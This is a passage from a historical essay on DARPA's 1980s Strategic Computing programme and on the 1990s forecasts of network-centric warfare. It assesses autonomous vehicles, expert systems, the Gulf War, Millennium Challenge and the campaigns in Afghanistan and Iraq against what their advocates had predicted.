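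One of the early programs distinguished road from dirt by colour, and engineers had to retune it by hand for each road and each kind of weather. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it labelled a point as road if its blue brightness was at least 10 higher than its red. It would correctly accept sunlit tarmac at 140 blue and 120 red and reject sunlit dirt at 110 blue and 150 red. But shaded ground gets most of its light from the blue sky, so the same dirt under a tree might measure 55 blue and 40 red, and the program would label it road and steer towards it.

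The University of Maryland, which supplied the first vision software, went through four road-following programs. The first sometimes calculated that the road had folded back underneath itself. The second assumed that the ground was flat. The third could handle hills but not curves, and the fourth handled both but was too slow for the vehicle's computers.

The day after the November 1987 demonstration, a panel of officials and researchers reviewed the project. Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, called the project "too much demo-driven". DARPA dropped the remaining milestones and offered the vehicle to researchers as a shared test bed, but few wanted to use it. The Army had never asked for a robot scout, and one officer complained that the vehicle was an easy target because it was huge, slow and painted white. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988, after spending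 more than $13 million on the first phase.

### The fighter and the fleet

The Pilot's Associate was more closely tied to its intended user, the Air Force, which largely ran the project. In March 1988 a team led by Lockheed demonstrated a version in a cockpit simulator. According to the Good Science Project, it dealt with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan and advised the pilot on evasive action. It needed 180 minutes to do the computing for a 30-minute flight, which was six times too slow, but faster computers were on the way.

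The harder problems came when the team tried to make the system work in realistic combat. Its expert systems had different goals and sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice. Lockheed's engineers made progress on this by having the software infer what the pilot was trying to do, but the system still could not recognise certain manoeuvres by other aircraft or predict where they would lead. The Air Force had hoped to fly it within about three years of the first demonstration, but by about 1991 this was clearly not going to happen. Two of the Air Force officers responsible wrote that year that the project "often needed nonexistent technology to implement the design".

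The Navy's systems did enter use. DARPA installed a test bed at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor, in a room near the operations staff, and fed it the same data the staff received. Officers tried each version and told the developers what was wrong with it. The first expert system tracked which ships were ready for service and helped allocate them to missions. By 1987 it did in 90 minutes what had taken the staff 15 hours.

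A second system went to sea on the aircraft carrier Carl Vinson in 1986. It could not keep up with events in real time, but the Navy liked it enough to send it on a six-month tour. Carnegie Mellon's researchers had no security clearances, so they developed it with invented data that they hoped resembled the real data, and the Navy added the classified information later.

These successes covered the easier part of what DARPA had described in 1983. Tracking one's own ships mostly requires applying known rules to reliable records. DARPA had also wanted systems that could work out what an enemy commander intends, which is much more like the problem the Pilot's Associate failed to solve.

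### Speech and logistics

Speech recognition did best against its targets. In 1987 a Carnegie Mellon system recognised 1,000 words from any speaker with 95 per cent accuracy, but took ten seconds to process each second of speech. By the end of the programme, systems could handle 10,000 words of continuous speech in moderate noise, as DARPA had planned.

They worked by combining two probabilities:

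$$P(\text{word} \mid \text{sound, context}) \propto P(\text{sound} \mid \text{word}) \times P(\text{word} \mid \text{context})$$

The first term on the right is how likely a speaker is to make that sound when saying the word. The second is how likely the word is to come next. "Right" and "write" sound the same, so the first term is the same for both. But if the program's examples contain "turn right" 200 times and "turn write" once, the second term is 200 times larger for "right". Researchers did not have to write a rule for this, as they would have for an expert system, because the program got both probabilities from examples of real speech and text.

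Roland and Shiman report that software for understanding written English also beat its targets, though it worked in narrow subjects. One system read naval reports about broken air compressors.

The most famous success was DART, a program for planning the movement of troops and supplies. DARPA added it after the original plan, and American forces used it in the 1991 Gulf War. Roland and Shiman report a claim that DART's value justified everything Strategic Computing spent on AI. *ARPA and SCI*, a review essay on their book, cites a stronger claim by Victor Reis, DARPA's director at the time, that DART had repaid 30 years of the agency's AI investment in a few months.

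Reis had an obvious interest in saying so, and neither version of the claim includes a calculation. The claim is still plausible, because moving an army costs so much. Cutting a $10 billion transport bill by 2 per cent would save $200 million. The essay points out that such a saving may reflect the expense of war, or the inefficiency of earlier planning, as much as the AI itself.

### Why the parts did not add up

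DARPA hoped to build one general expert system, a framework that could hold any specialist's rules and serve the vehicle, the cockpit and the fleet. It paid two companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to develop competing versions. Teknowledge's was late and did not do what the company had promised. After their leader left in 1987, IntelliCorp's researchers each worked on their own piece, and nobody made the pieces fit together.

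Faster computers could not solve the main problem, which was writing the rules. MYCIN, a medical expert system of the early 1970s, had taken 20 person-years to produce 475 rules. DARPA wanted 30,000. At MYCIN's rate that would have taken

$$\frac{30{,}000}{475} \times 20 \approx 1{,}260 \text{ person-years}$$

Better tools could reduce this, but rules also interfere with one another. A typical system in 1983 had 2,000 rules, which form about 2 million pairs, any of which might conflict. Increasing the number of rules 15-fold, to 30,000, increases the number of pairs 225-fold, to about 450 million.

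Jack Schwartz, a mathematician who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, thought the whole idea was mistaken. He argued that expert systems succeeded through clever programming for one problem at a time, and that AI had found no general principles that carried over to the next. The companies' experience supports him. By 1987 Teknowledge's research director, Frederick Hayes-Roth, described the goal as 10,000 rules or more, and in 1992 he gave no predictions about speed. Both firms went back mainly to building custom software.

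Vision also lacked a general method, and it was short of computing power. According to the National Research council, about 100 million instructions a second were available when the vehicle project ended in 1989. In 1983 DARPA had estimated that the vehicle would need between 10 billion and a trillion, which is 100 to 10,000 times as many. But nobody knew how to write a program that would have used the extra power well. By 1987 DARPA had withdrawn its promise of vision good enough for reconnaissance in changing surroundings.

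Parallel computers made much better progress. The second model of the Connection Machine, which had about 65,000 simple processors, reached 2 to 10 billion arithmetic operations a second on large problems by 1988. DARPA had expected such machines to remove the main obstacle to AI. The machines were good at simulating physical systems, and the agency gradually moved its money and attention to "high performance computing".

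Each application did about as well as its weakest essential part. The Navy's planning systems and DART needed rules and data but not computer vision. The land vehicle could not do its job without vision, however good its route planning became.

### "For want of connection"

Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme "failed for want of connection" between components, between research groups, and between researchers and the people who would use their work.

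DARPA hired Martin Marietta to build the Autonomous Land Vehicle before it signed up most of the researchers who were supposed to develop its vision system. MIT did not get its vision contract until August 1985, three months after the vehicle's first demonstration. University researchers wrote software for the Unix operating system, which Martin Marietta's computers did not run at first. The company also had no link to DARPA's own network, the ARPANET, until at least late 1987.

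The demonstrations made this worse. In the two months before one of them, engineers ran more than 400 tests, which left little time for anybody else's experiments. A public failure would have been embarrassing, so Martin Marietta chose safe, familiar components over the new ones the programme was paying to develop. One contractor's obstacle-avoidance software was so specialised for roads that the company could not test it in a car park.

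Management also changed often. Kahn, Cooper and Conway, who had launched the programme, all left in 1985. DARPA had seven directors, one of them acting, during the programme's ten years, and Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme. One manager, Schwartz, thought an agency with DARPA's budget should fund fields that were already moving fast, and he compared pursuing AI by existing methods to rowing to the moon. The agency's spending on AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989.

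Budget cuts had already damaged the program by then. Salisbury (2020), in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, reports that Congress took $47.5 million from DARPA at the end of 1985, just before a new law imposed automatic cuts across the government. The budget for new computer designs fell from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million during 1986, and some applications never got the parallel machines they were meant to use.

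*ARPA and SCI* rejects most of this as an explanation. It argues that expert systems and robot vehicles failed because they were too hard for the methods and computers of the time, and that different managers would have made little difference.

Carnegie Mellon's work is a partial test of the two explanations. The university built its own vehicle, a converted van called NavLab, which first ran in 1986. Its researchers didn't have to prepare for public demonstrations, and they could drive the van at ten centimetres a second if that helped them understand a problem. They worked closely with the university's computer designers, and much of their software went to Martin Marietta. They had most of the connection that the main project lacked, but in 1991 they still reported that no single vision system could handle every kind of road.

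This suggests that bad management wasted time and money but was not the main reason for the failure. Even a perfectly organised programme would have had no general vision system to connect to its vehicle. Roland and Shiman come close to accepting this when they write that no rational plan can connect components that have yet to be invented.

### A good investment with the wrong name?

Strategic Computing looks better when judged by what the country got for its billion dollars than by what DARPA promised. Roland and Shiman call it "a pot of money used to nourish the technology base" and think DARPA probably spent it at least as well as most government research programmes. By 1988 the programme had helped about 100 people earn doctorates in computer science. Its chip-making service gave students and researchers working copies of their own designs within about two months. The Good Science Project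 defends even the land vehicle, arguing that testing on a real road exposed weaknesses in vision research that laboratory work had hidden.

Salisbury agrees that grand projects produce useful by-products, but thinks these look small beside the cost and the original goals. In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* (Times Higher Education, 2004), the computer scientist Jonathan Bowen writes that while DARPA spent huge sums on AI, Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no financial support, and that Strategic Computing largely left out research on networks. Nobody could have foreseen the Web's development in 1983, and DARPA was funding network research from other budgets, but the comparison is a fair reminder that the money had other possible uses.

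It is also hard to know what would have happened without the programme. Commercial microcomputers, which Frederick Brooks had recommended, were improving anyway. Carnegie Mellon's third NavLab, a Honda Accord, ran on an ordinary notebook computer that Strategic Computing had not helped develop. And a team at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, working outside the programme, had a vehicle driving at 100 km/h on the autobahn by the end of the 1980s, although it could not detect obstacles.

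The forecast was wrong, since Congress had paid for three military machines by stated dates, but on balance the money was probably reasonably well spent.

### What became of the goals

The breakthrough in road speed came from neural networks, a method that Strategic Computing had mostly ignored. A neural network is a program made of simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. In 1988 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, described ALVINN, a neural network that took in a picture of the road and produced a steering direction. While a person drove, ALVINN adjusted its weights to reduce the difference between its steering direction and the driver's, so nobody had to program in what the edge of a road looked like.

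The National Research Council credits ALVINN with raising road speeds from 20 km/h to more than 80 km/h by 1991. DARPA's 1983 plan had called for 80 km/h by 1990, so the goal was met about a year late, and by a learning program instead of the hand-written ones the planners expected.

In 1995 Pomerleau and a colleague crossed the United States in a later NavLab. A newer program steered 98 per cent of the way while they worked the pedals, but it could not handle freshly laid asphalt in Kansas at night without painted lines. A driverless car would also have to steer the other 2 per cent, which was about 56 miles of the roughly 2,800-mile trip.

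DARPA returned to the problem with a series of prize races called the Grand Challenges. In 2004 it offered $1 million to any team whose vehicle could drive itself across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert, and the best vehicle travelled a little over 7 miles. The next year five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. Stanford University's vehicle won in just under seven hours, at an average of about 31 km/h. Its lasers found smooth ground nearby, and its software learned what that ground looked like to the camera and searched for more of it further ahead. The software kept relearning the colour of the road, so changes in the light caused much less trouble than they had in 1985.

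This came close to the robot scout proposed in 1983, but DARPA gave the teams their route as a list of coordinates, and the vehicles did not have to look for an enemy. In the 2007 contest, vehicles completed a course with other traffic, and Carnegie Mellon won.

From about 2012, faster chips and large sets of labelled images made it practical to train neural networks with many more layers than ALVINN's three. This approach, called deep learning, soon replaced hand-designed methods in vision and older statistical methods in speech. Programs trained on text can now discuss a plan with their users, a capability DARPA had scheduled for 1990.

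Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities. The best known belong to Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project. Waymo reports that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have over the same distance. *ARPA and SCI* argues that Waymo probably would not exist without the Grand Challenges, which descended from the vehicles of the 1980s.

Unusual situations still cause trouble for self-driving cars. In May 2025 Waymo issued a software recall because some of its cars had run into gates and chains, and in December 2025 it issued another because some had driven past stopped school buses. Waymo's cars drive on mapped roads, among people who mostly want them to get through safely, whereas DARPA's scout was supposed to cross open country in a war.

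### Which claims failed?

| Goal | Planned for | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise 10,000 words from any speaker | 1992 | Achieved by the end of the programme in 1993 |
| Drive on roads at 80 km/h | 1990 | Achieved by 1991, with a neural network |
| Drive long distances across country | 1993 | Achieved in 2005, on a route that people had chosen |
| Electronic crew member for a fighter | 1993 | Not ready when work stopped |
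| General expert system with 30,000 rules | 1993 | Never achieved |

The first claim, that the technology would work, was either wrong or early, depending on which technology is meant. DARPA was wrong about expert systems as a route to general intelligence, and more time would not have helped. Computers did eventually understand speech and drive vehicles, as DARPA expected, but it got the fourth claim, the date, wrong by about a year for some of these goals and more than two decades for others.

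The second claim, about the effect of intelligent machines on war, had not been properly tested by 1993. Cutting 15 hours of staff work to 90 minutes was useful, but it did not change the nature of war. The AI tools that sifted data for American forces in the war on Iran are much closer to what DARPA had in mind for the Navy, but their effect on the outcome of wars is still uncertain.

The third claim was not tested either, because no opponent ever faced these machines. The land vehicle would probably have done badly against one. Stray dirt and the shadow of a tree could mislead it, so an enemy could have misled it deliberately by shoveling dirt into its path.

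## What did the forecasters of the 1990s claim?

In the 1970s Soviet officers began to argue that computers would transform war even without machine intelligence. According to CSBA's *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs*, they had in mind precision weapons, sensors that could watch wide areas, and computerised command. Together these would form a "reconnaissance-strike complex", a network that could find and accurately hit targets far behind the front without nuclear weapons. The idea's leading advocate was Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff.

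The Soviet officers were reacting to American projects such as Assault Breaker, a DARPA plan of the 1970s to destroy Soviet tank columns with guided weapons before they reached the front. The Soviet Union had relied on having more tanks than NATO, and its officers feared that quality would matter more than quantity. Andrew Marshall recalled in a 2002 foreword to Krepinevich's study that his office had noticed this fear. The office concluded that increasing the fear would be useful, and that investing further in the weapons that caused it would do so.

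Around the end of 1990, Marshall asked Krepinevich, an Army officer who had just joined his staff, to work out whether the Soviet theorists were right. Krepinevich consulted panels of experts, who mostly agreed with them. In his July 1992 study he wrote that military capabilities might grow tenfold or more over those of the previous 10 to 20 years. He thought the change could take another one or two decades. He also suggested that tanks would move into a supporting role and that aircraft carriers might lose importance to missiles and drones.

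Krepinevich hedged his forecast carefully, but it is hard to grade because he gave no unit for "capabilities" and expected a revolution to change how people measured military effectiveness. It is easy to check whether an air force can hit ten times as many targets in a day, but much less clear what it would mean for a country to be ten times better at winning wars.

### What the Gulf War seemed to prove

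In January 1991, while Marshall and Krepinevich were still discussing the idea, an American-led coalition went to war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. In the first 24 hours, coalition aircraft flew about 1,300 attack missions against 152 targets, or fewer than nine per target, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Firing for Effects*. By comparison, 228 American bombers attacked the ball-bearing plants of a single town in one raid in October 1943.

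The coalition won in six weeks, and about 240 of its roughly 795,000 troops died. *Reflecting on the Revolution in Military Affairs* (Collins and Futter, 2016) cites the political scientist Stephen Biddle's comparison that coalition casualties were less than 0.5% of the reported official projections. William Perry, who had promoted many of the new weapons as a Pentagon official in the 1970s, wrote that they had given American forces "a revolutionary advance in military capability".

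Krepinevich was more cautious. He compared the war to the 1917 battle of Cambrai, where the British first used tanks in large numbers but showed only a glimpse of what tanks would later do. The Americans had needed nearly six months to connect their systems well enough to use even a fraction of their potential, and he thought the Iraqis could have interfered with those systems in many simple ways.

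He also hoped that better information would help planners identify which targets mattered, a problem that had troubled the bomber planners of the Second World War. Analysts could study a country in peacetime and use simulations to work out which power stations, headquarters or communications links it needed most. But he admitted that this would be difficult. During the Gulf War, the Americans had discovered how little they knew about Iraq's Scud missiles and nuclear facilities, and they often could not tell whether they had destroyed what they hit.

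Krepinevich later noted in *The Unfinished Revolution in Military Affairs*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that only 7 per cent of the bombs the coalition dropped on Iraq were precision-guided. Believers could infer that a force using only guided bombs would do far better still, while sceptics could answer that something else must have contributed a great deal to the victory, since guided bombs were so rare.

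### Lifting the fog of war

The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz wrote that commanders act in a kind of fog, because much of what they hear about the enemy is uncertain or false. Admiral William Owens, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff from 1994 to 1996, believed that technology could largely remove this fog. He proposed joining the sensors, computers and weapons of all the services into a "system of systems". In his book *Lifting the Fog of War* (2000), he argued that American commanders could soon watch everything important in an area 200 miles on a side, day or night, in any weather.

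Others went further. In 1997 the Air Force announced that in the first quarter of the twenty-first century it would be possible to find, track and target "anything of consequence" on the Earth's surface almost in real time. *Joint Vision 2010*, the official plan of the Joint Chiefs' chairman, General John Shalikashvili, made the slightly vaguer prediction that by 2010 information and new technology would let American forces achieve the effects of a massed army without massing one.

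These claims are bolder than Krepinevich's because they have deadlines and make little allowance for an enemy who hides. A sensor that can find every tank in an open desert may be unable to identify a fighter carrying a rifle under his coat.

### From shared information to lockout

In January 1998 Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka, a technical adviser to the Joint Staff, published *Network-Centric Warfare: Its Origin and Future* in the naval journal Proceedings. They argued that the armed forces should stop thinking mainly about ships, tanks and aircraft and think instead about the network that joined them. Garstka and two colleagues gave a longer account the next year. Alberts, Garstka and Stein, in *Network Centric Warfare*, describe a chain of effects that runs roughly as follows:

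1. A network lets sensors, commanders and weapons share what they know.
2. Everyone then has much the same accurate picture of the battle.
3. Units that share this picture and understand the commander's aim can coordinate with one another without waiting for orders, which the theory calls self-synchronisation.
4. Commanders and units decide and act faster than the enemy can.
5. The enemy's options disappear faster than it can find new ones, until it has none left that would achieve its aims. The theory calls this lockout.

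The forecasters had real examples of the early steps. In the Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability, ships and aircraft combine their radar readings, so a ship can fire at an incoming missile using information from another ship's radar. When the United States sent two carrier groups towards Taiwan during a crisis with China in the mid-1990s, Vice Admiral Archie Clemins and his subordinates used email and video conferences to cut their planning time from days to hours.

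The third step requires an armed force to change who makes decisions. Alberts and his co-authors describe a naval exercise in which F-14 pilots were already tracking the bombers attacking their fleet when a controller on a ship diverted them to targets that did not exist. A faster radio would not have helped, because the controller had worse information than the pilots but still gave the orders. The Navy later let its pilots attack whatever they could see unless a commander told them not to.

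Lockout is the boldest step, and an invented example shows how it might work. An enemy general can attack along any of four roads and needs 12 hours to move his division from one to another. If the Americans take 24 hours to notice a move and block the new road, he gets through. If they take four hours, they block each road before he can use it, and once all four are blocked he can no longer attack.

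This argument depends on a threshold. Cutting the American response time from 24 hours to 13 gains nothing, but cutting it from 13 to 11 decides the battle. The argument also depends on the Americans knowing all the general's options. If he can send his men through the hills on foot in small groups, closing the roads does not lock him out.

The book's best evidence for a large effect comes from an analysis of attacks on anti-aircraft missile sites. Aircraft with radar-homing missiles destroyed almost none of the sites, because the sites' operators changed their behaviour to avoid being hit. Connecting the aircraft to better sensors improved the result. When the Army's ground-launched missiles were added to the network, the combined force destroyed nearly all of the sites. Alberts and colleagues suggested that a side that loses half of something important at the outset also loses its strategy,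 and wrote, "That stops wars." But the analysis covered missile sites rather than whole wars, and they themselves called the reasoning behind lockout "still unproven".

Much of the theory came from business. The book's examples include Dell, which built computers only after customers ordered them and so needed much less stock. The idea of lockout came from markets in which one product shuts out its rivals, as VHS video recorders did to Betamax.

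### Why counting links does not measure combat power

AFCEA, a professional association for military communications, published an article calling Metcalfe's Law the fundamental principle behind network-centric thinking. According to this law, the value of a network grows with the square of the number of its members.

The reasoning starts from a count of possible links. Each of $n$ units can link to $n-1$ others, and since this counts every pair twice, the number of pairs is

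$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

Ten units have 45 possible links and 20 units have 190. Alberts and his co-authors count each direction separately, which gives 90 and 380. Either way, doubling the number of units slightly more than quadruples the number of links. The book calls this growth exponential, but it is much slower than that. A quantity that doubled with each new unit would grow 1,024-fold between 10 units and 20.

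The arithmetic correctly counts opportunities to communicate, but combat power would grow at the same rate only if every link were equally useful, and most are not. An artillery battery gains a lot from a link to the scout who can see its target and almost nothing from a link to a supply depot 300 miles away.

More links also mean more messages to read. Suppose every unit sends a report to every other unit once every five minutes.

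| Units | Possible links | Reports reaching each unit per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 108 |
| 20 | 190 | 228 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 1,188 |

With 100 units, a report arrives about every three seconds. Software can filter the reports, but then most of the links contribute very little. The network also spreads errors, so a scout who mistakes a school bus for a missile launcher can mislead 99 other units at once.

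Ammunition also limits how much a network can add. Twenty guns with 40 shells each can fire 800 shells, however many links join them. If a quarter of the shells were already hitting something worthwhile, perfect information could at most quadruple the effect. A network therefore helps most where forces are wasting most of their effort. This may be why the gain against the missile sites was so large, since the aircraft destroyed almost none of them without the network.

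Alberts and his co-authors knew about some of these problems. In an appendix, they wrote that most possible interactions would never happen and that the value of those that did would vary widely. Yet the main text still includes a chart with the statement "power is proportional to N²".

### Transformation

In 1997 the National Defense Panel, a group of outside experts that Congress had set up, urged the Pentagon to spend an extra $5 billion to $10 billion a year on transforming the armed forces. The panel, which included Krepinevich, also worried about threats that had not arisen in the Gulf War, such as terrorist attacks on American soil.

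Donald Rumsfeld, who became defence secretary in 2001, made "transformation" official policy and put Cebrowski in charge of a new Office of Force Transformation. That year the Pentagon sent Congress a report on network-centric warfare that repeated the theory's main argument that a strong network improves information sharing, which improves everyone's picture of the battle, which speeds up command, and that together these "dramatically increase mission effectiveness". Four years later, officials were still struggling to turn this into something they could build, and the National Academies' *Network Science* (2005) described defining and implementing the concept as "a huge challenge".

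The Army's Future Combat Systems, which the Pentagon cancelled in 2009, took the theory furthest. The Army planned 18 kinds of vehicle, robot, sensor and weapon, joined by one network. It wanted armoured vehicles of about 20 tons, light enough to fly in a C-130 transport aircraft. An Abrams tank weighs about 70 tons, and most of that weight protects the crew when the tank is hit. The new vehicles could carry far less armour, so their crews would have to find the enemy first and destroy it from a distance.

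That demands extremely good information. Suppose the network reveals 95 per cent of hidden enemies in time, and any enemy it misses destroys the vehicle. The chance that a vehicle survives 20 such encounters is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

Even with a network that missed only one enemy in 20, the Army would lose nearly two-thirds of these vehicles. The numbers are invented and leave out the armour and active defences the vehicles would still have had, but they show why replacing armour with information is risky.

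### What the critics said

Many of the critics attacked the assumption that opponents would not find a way to counter the new technology. In *The Revolution in Military Affairs and Conflict Short of War* (1994), Metz and Kievit, two analysts at the US Army War College, expected the technology to help much less against terrorists and insurgents than against conventional armies. They also predicted that future enemies would not try to match American technology and would probably attack the willingness of the American public or US allies to keep fighting.

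In Brookings' *Beware the "RMA'nia!"*, Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst who later made graded forecasts of his own, examined military sensors. Weather, dust and smoke had interfered with sensors in the Gulf War, and some aircraft radars had trouble telling tanks from trucks. Iraq had made no serious attempt to confuse the precision weapons, but a better-prepared enemy could use flares, noise and smoke against them. "We had information dominance in Somalia," remarked Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, but when gunmen in Mogadishu fired about 60 mortars during the American operation there in 1992–94, American forces spotted and destroyed only about two.

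Others considered a war in which both sides had the technology. *Reflections on the Revolution in Military Affairs*, a 1990s essay from the Project on Defense Alternatives, compares such a war to the Western Front in 1914–18. Artillery observers on both sides could call down fire on anything that moved, so both armies hid in trenches and neither could advance. Computers and communications equipment come mainly from private companies, so other rich countries could buy or build them too.

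The Marine colonel T. X. Hammes objected to the comparison with business. His *War Isn't A Rational Business* summarised the theory as claiming that enemies would be so outmatched that they would have to submit. A company that can no longer make a profit will usually leave the market, but a government or a guerrilla army may fight on for years after its prospects become hopeless. Thomas Barnett, a professor at the Naval War College who later went to work for Cebrowski, published a list of the theory's "seven deadly sins" soon after the 1998 article appeared.

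### Technology and Iraqi mistakes

Stephen Biddle offered the most useful explanation of the Gulf War in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996). He argued that neither new technology nor superior skill alone could explain the coalition's low losses. The technology let skilled troops punish mistakes far more severely than before, and the Iraqis made many.

Biddle took much of his evidence from 73 Easting, a tank battle in the Iraqi desert. Many Iraqi crews had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The mounds made the tanks easier to spot, and American shells went straight through the sand. The Iraqis had also posted too few lookouts, and they shot badly. American gunners had thermal sights, which detect heat, and could see the Iraqis through blowing sand. In the computer simulations of the battle that Biddle examined, American losses rose sharply if the Iraqis avoided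 their mistakes, even though the Americans kept their technology.

A table with invented numbers shows the logic. Each entry is the number of vehicles an attacker loses.

| | Careful defender | Careless defender |
|---|---|---|
| Old technology | 100 | 60 |
| New technology | 80 | 2 |

A forecaster who has seen the new technology used only against careless defenders will conclude that it cuts losses by 97 per cent against every opponent, when it cuts them by only 20 per cent against a careful defender.

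Other research supports the importance of skill. Collins and Futter describe Daryl Press's account of the battle of al-Burqan, where two Iraqi brigades surprised lightly armed US Marines under cover of fog and smoke from burning oil wells. Although the Marines could not yet call on aircraft or artillery, they destroyed at least 100 armoured vehicles without losing a man.

H. R. McMaster, one of the American commanders at 73 Easting, reached a similar conclusion about the theory. His tank and cavalry troop had destroyed dozens of Iraqi vehicles in under half an hour without a loss. His later Army War College paper *Crack in the Foundation*, which Biddle supervised, attacked the assumption that American forces would have "dominant knowledge" in future wars.

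If Biddle was right, the Pentagon could still expect easy victories over armies as careless as Iraq's, and it might face many such armies. But it would be a mistake to pay for its new networks by cutting the training of the people who used them.

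## How did network-centric warfare fare in the wars that followed?

Networks made armed forces much better at destroying enemies they could find. That helped the United States defeat Iraq's army in three weeks in 2003, but opponents in Afghanistan, Iraq and Lebanon learned to stay hidden. In Ukraine both sides had cheap versions of the technology, and neither could break through.

### Fighters with a data link

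The best evidence for network-centric warfare came from training flights in the mid-1990s. The US Air Force flew more than 12,000 sorties (flights by single aircraft) to compare F-15 fighters with only voice radio to F-15s that also had Link 16. This data link shows each pilot the aircraft detected by any of the pilots or by their supporting radar plane. RAND's *Network-Centric Operations Case Study* (Gonzales, Hollywood and colleagues, 2005) analysed the results. The table gives the number of enemy aircraft shot down for each friendly one lost.

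| | Voice only | Voice and Link 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 3.10 | 8.11 |
| Night | 3.62 | 9.40 |

At the daytime rates, shooting down 100 enemy aircraft would cost about 32 fighters without the link and 12 with it.

A controller speaking over the radio can pass on about three aircraft positions every ten seconds. In that time a jet flying at 250 metres a second moves 2.5 kilometres, which makes its old position nearly useless, so if nine aircraft are in the air, the controller can keep a pilot up to date on only about a third of them. The Link 16 data link can carry 128 positions a second. Pilots who had it spent less time working out where everybody was, and wingmen, who usually guard their leader, were free to attack. Some pilots chased an enemy towards colleagues who were waiting with their radars off.

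The Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation paid for RAND's study, and John Garstka, who had helped invent the theory, supervised it. But the figures came from earlier Air Force tests, which used otherwise identical aircraft. AFCEA reports a similar result for British pilots, who had at best drawn against F-15s until Link 16 and new tactics gave them a ratio of about four to one.

Air combat suits a network unusually well because it involves few aircraft, with little to hide behind. RAND's researchers chose it partly for its simplicity. They also studied the Army's Stryker brigade, which has wheeled armoured vehicles and a digital network. In a May 2003 exercise, it had better information and fought more effectively than a light infantry brigade without such a network, according to Aviation Week's *SBCT exercise showed benefits of net-centric operation, RAND says*. That comparison is weaker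 evidence for the network's value, since light infantry also lack the Stryker's armour and speed.

### Millennium Challenge

In July and August 2002 the Pentagon tested "rapid decisive operations", a new concept closely related to network-centric warfare, in a $250 million war game called Millennium Challenge. The scenario was a war in the Persian Gulf in 2007. U.S. Joint Forces Command, which ran the game, counted more than 13,500 participants at 25 locations, some in real units and others in computer simulations. Paul Van Riper, the retired Marine general who had mocked claims of information dominance in Somalia, commanded the enemy, known as Red.

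The American side, Blue, sent Red an ultimatum and moved ships into the Gulf. Van Riper decided that Blue was about to attack and struck first. Blue had received two warnings. It had noted in its intelligence summary of 15 July that Red seemed to be training to hit a valuable target with several kinds of missile at once, and on 26 July Red rehearsed the attack with about two-thirds of the aircraft. Red also launched attacks from commercial ships, and it defeated the Blue battle group in ten minutes, according to the National Security Archive (2024), whose request led the Pentagon to declassify part of Van Riper's report.

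In that report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), Van Riper wrote that a retired naval officer judged Blue's losses to include major warships and four amphibious ships. By his account, the exercise's controllers ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships, because Blue needed the others to continue. The simulation had wrongly prevented Blue from shooting down missiles fired from aircraft, but when the officer discounted every hit by those missiles, Blue's losses fell by only one ship.

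Red also avoided Blue's eavesdropping by sending its most sensitive messages by courier and signalling to aircraft with flashing lights from control towers. Blue failed for several days to find the Red commander in the simulation, so the controllers gave Blue his location each day until his scheduled death on 9 August.

From 29 July the exercise director gave orders directly to Red's forces. Controllers had Red turn on its air-defence radars so that Blue could destroy them. They also had the defenders of two islands surrender, because Blue was too weak to take all four islands.

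General William Kernan, who headed Joint Forces Command, told DVIDS, the American military's news service, that Red had been "free-thinking" but that controllers sometimes had to constrain it to get everything done. This was reasonable for a training event, since thousands of real troops were waiting to practise their landings, but it means that Blue's later successes are no evidence for the concept. Red's opening strike is better evidence, though only from a simulation, and Van Riper acknowledged that the designers might have made Red too strong.

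### Afghanistan

When American bombing of Afghanistan began in October 2001, Taliban fighters often stood on ridge lines, where American observers could see them from up to ten kilometres away. The Americans directed guided bombs onto them while local allies advanced, and the Taliban lost every major city in about two months.

The Taliban and their al-Qaeda allies adapted within weeks. By late October they were smearing their vehicles with mud. Near the village of Bai Beche, defenders in covered trenches survived more than two days of heavy bombing. On 5 November they drove back the first cavalry charge by America's Afghan allies, but a second charge broke through.

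The hardest test was Operation Anaconda in March 2002, when about 1,500 Western and 2,000 Afghan troops attacked roughly 1,000 enemy fighters in the mountains of the Shah-i-Kot valley. The Americans had concentrated every available surveillance system on an area of ten kilometres by ten beforehand, but they found fewer than half of the enemy's positions before their troops ran into them. Fighters sheltered under overhanging rocks, stayed off the radio and dressed like local herdsmen. *Anaconda*, a critical account of the planning, puts the enemy force at five to ten times what planners had expected. The American commander later told Air & Space Forces Magazine that only about half of the intelligence had been right.

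By Brookings' count, American and French aircraft dropped more than 3,000 bombs during the battle, about three for every enemy fighter. At one command post, American infantry found the defenders still shooting even though five 2,000-pound guided bombs had left craters around it.

Kugler, Baranick and Binnendijk (2009), in *Operation Anaconda*, wrote that the battle "did not conform to theories of information-age battles". Commanders had planned for two or three days of fighting, but it took 14, and eight Americans died. Soldiers found most of the hidden enemy positions by coming under fire from them. Other problems were unrelated to sensors. The Afghan allies, who made up about half of the ground force, withdrew early, and bad weather delayed many of the Americans. Kugler and his co-authors still concluded that modern weapons and information systems played a major role in the eventual victory.

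### Iraq in 2003 and after

Guided weapons spread quickly after the Gulf War. The table combines Brookings' count for Afghanistan with figures for the other campaigns from Barrett-Taylor and Wilde's *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* (2025).

| Campaign | Share of munitions that were guided |
|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | 8% |
| Kosovo, 1999 | 29% |
| Afghanistan, October 2001 to January 2002 | 56% |
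| Iraq, 2003 | 68% |

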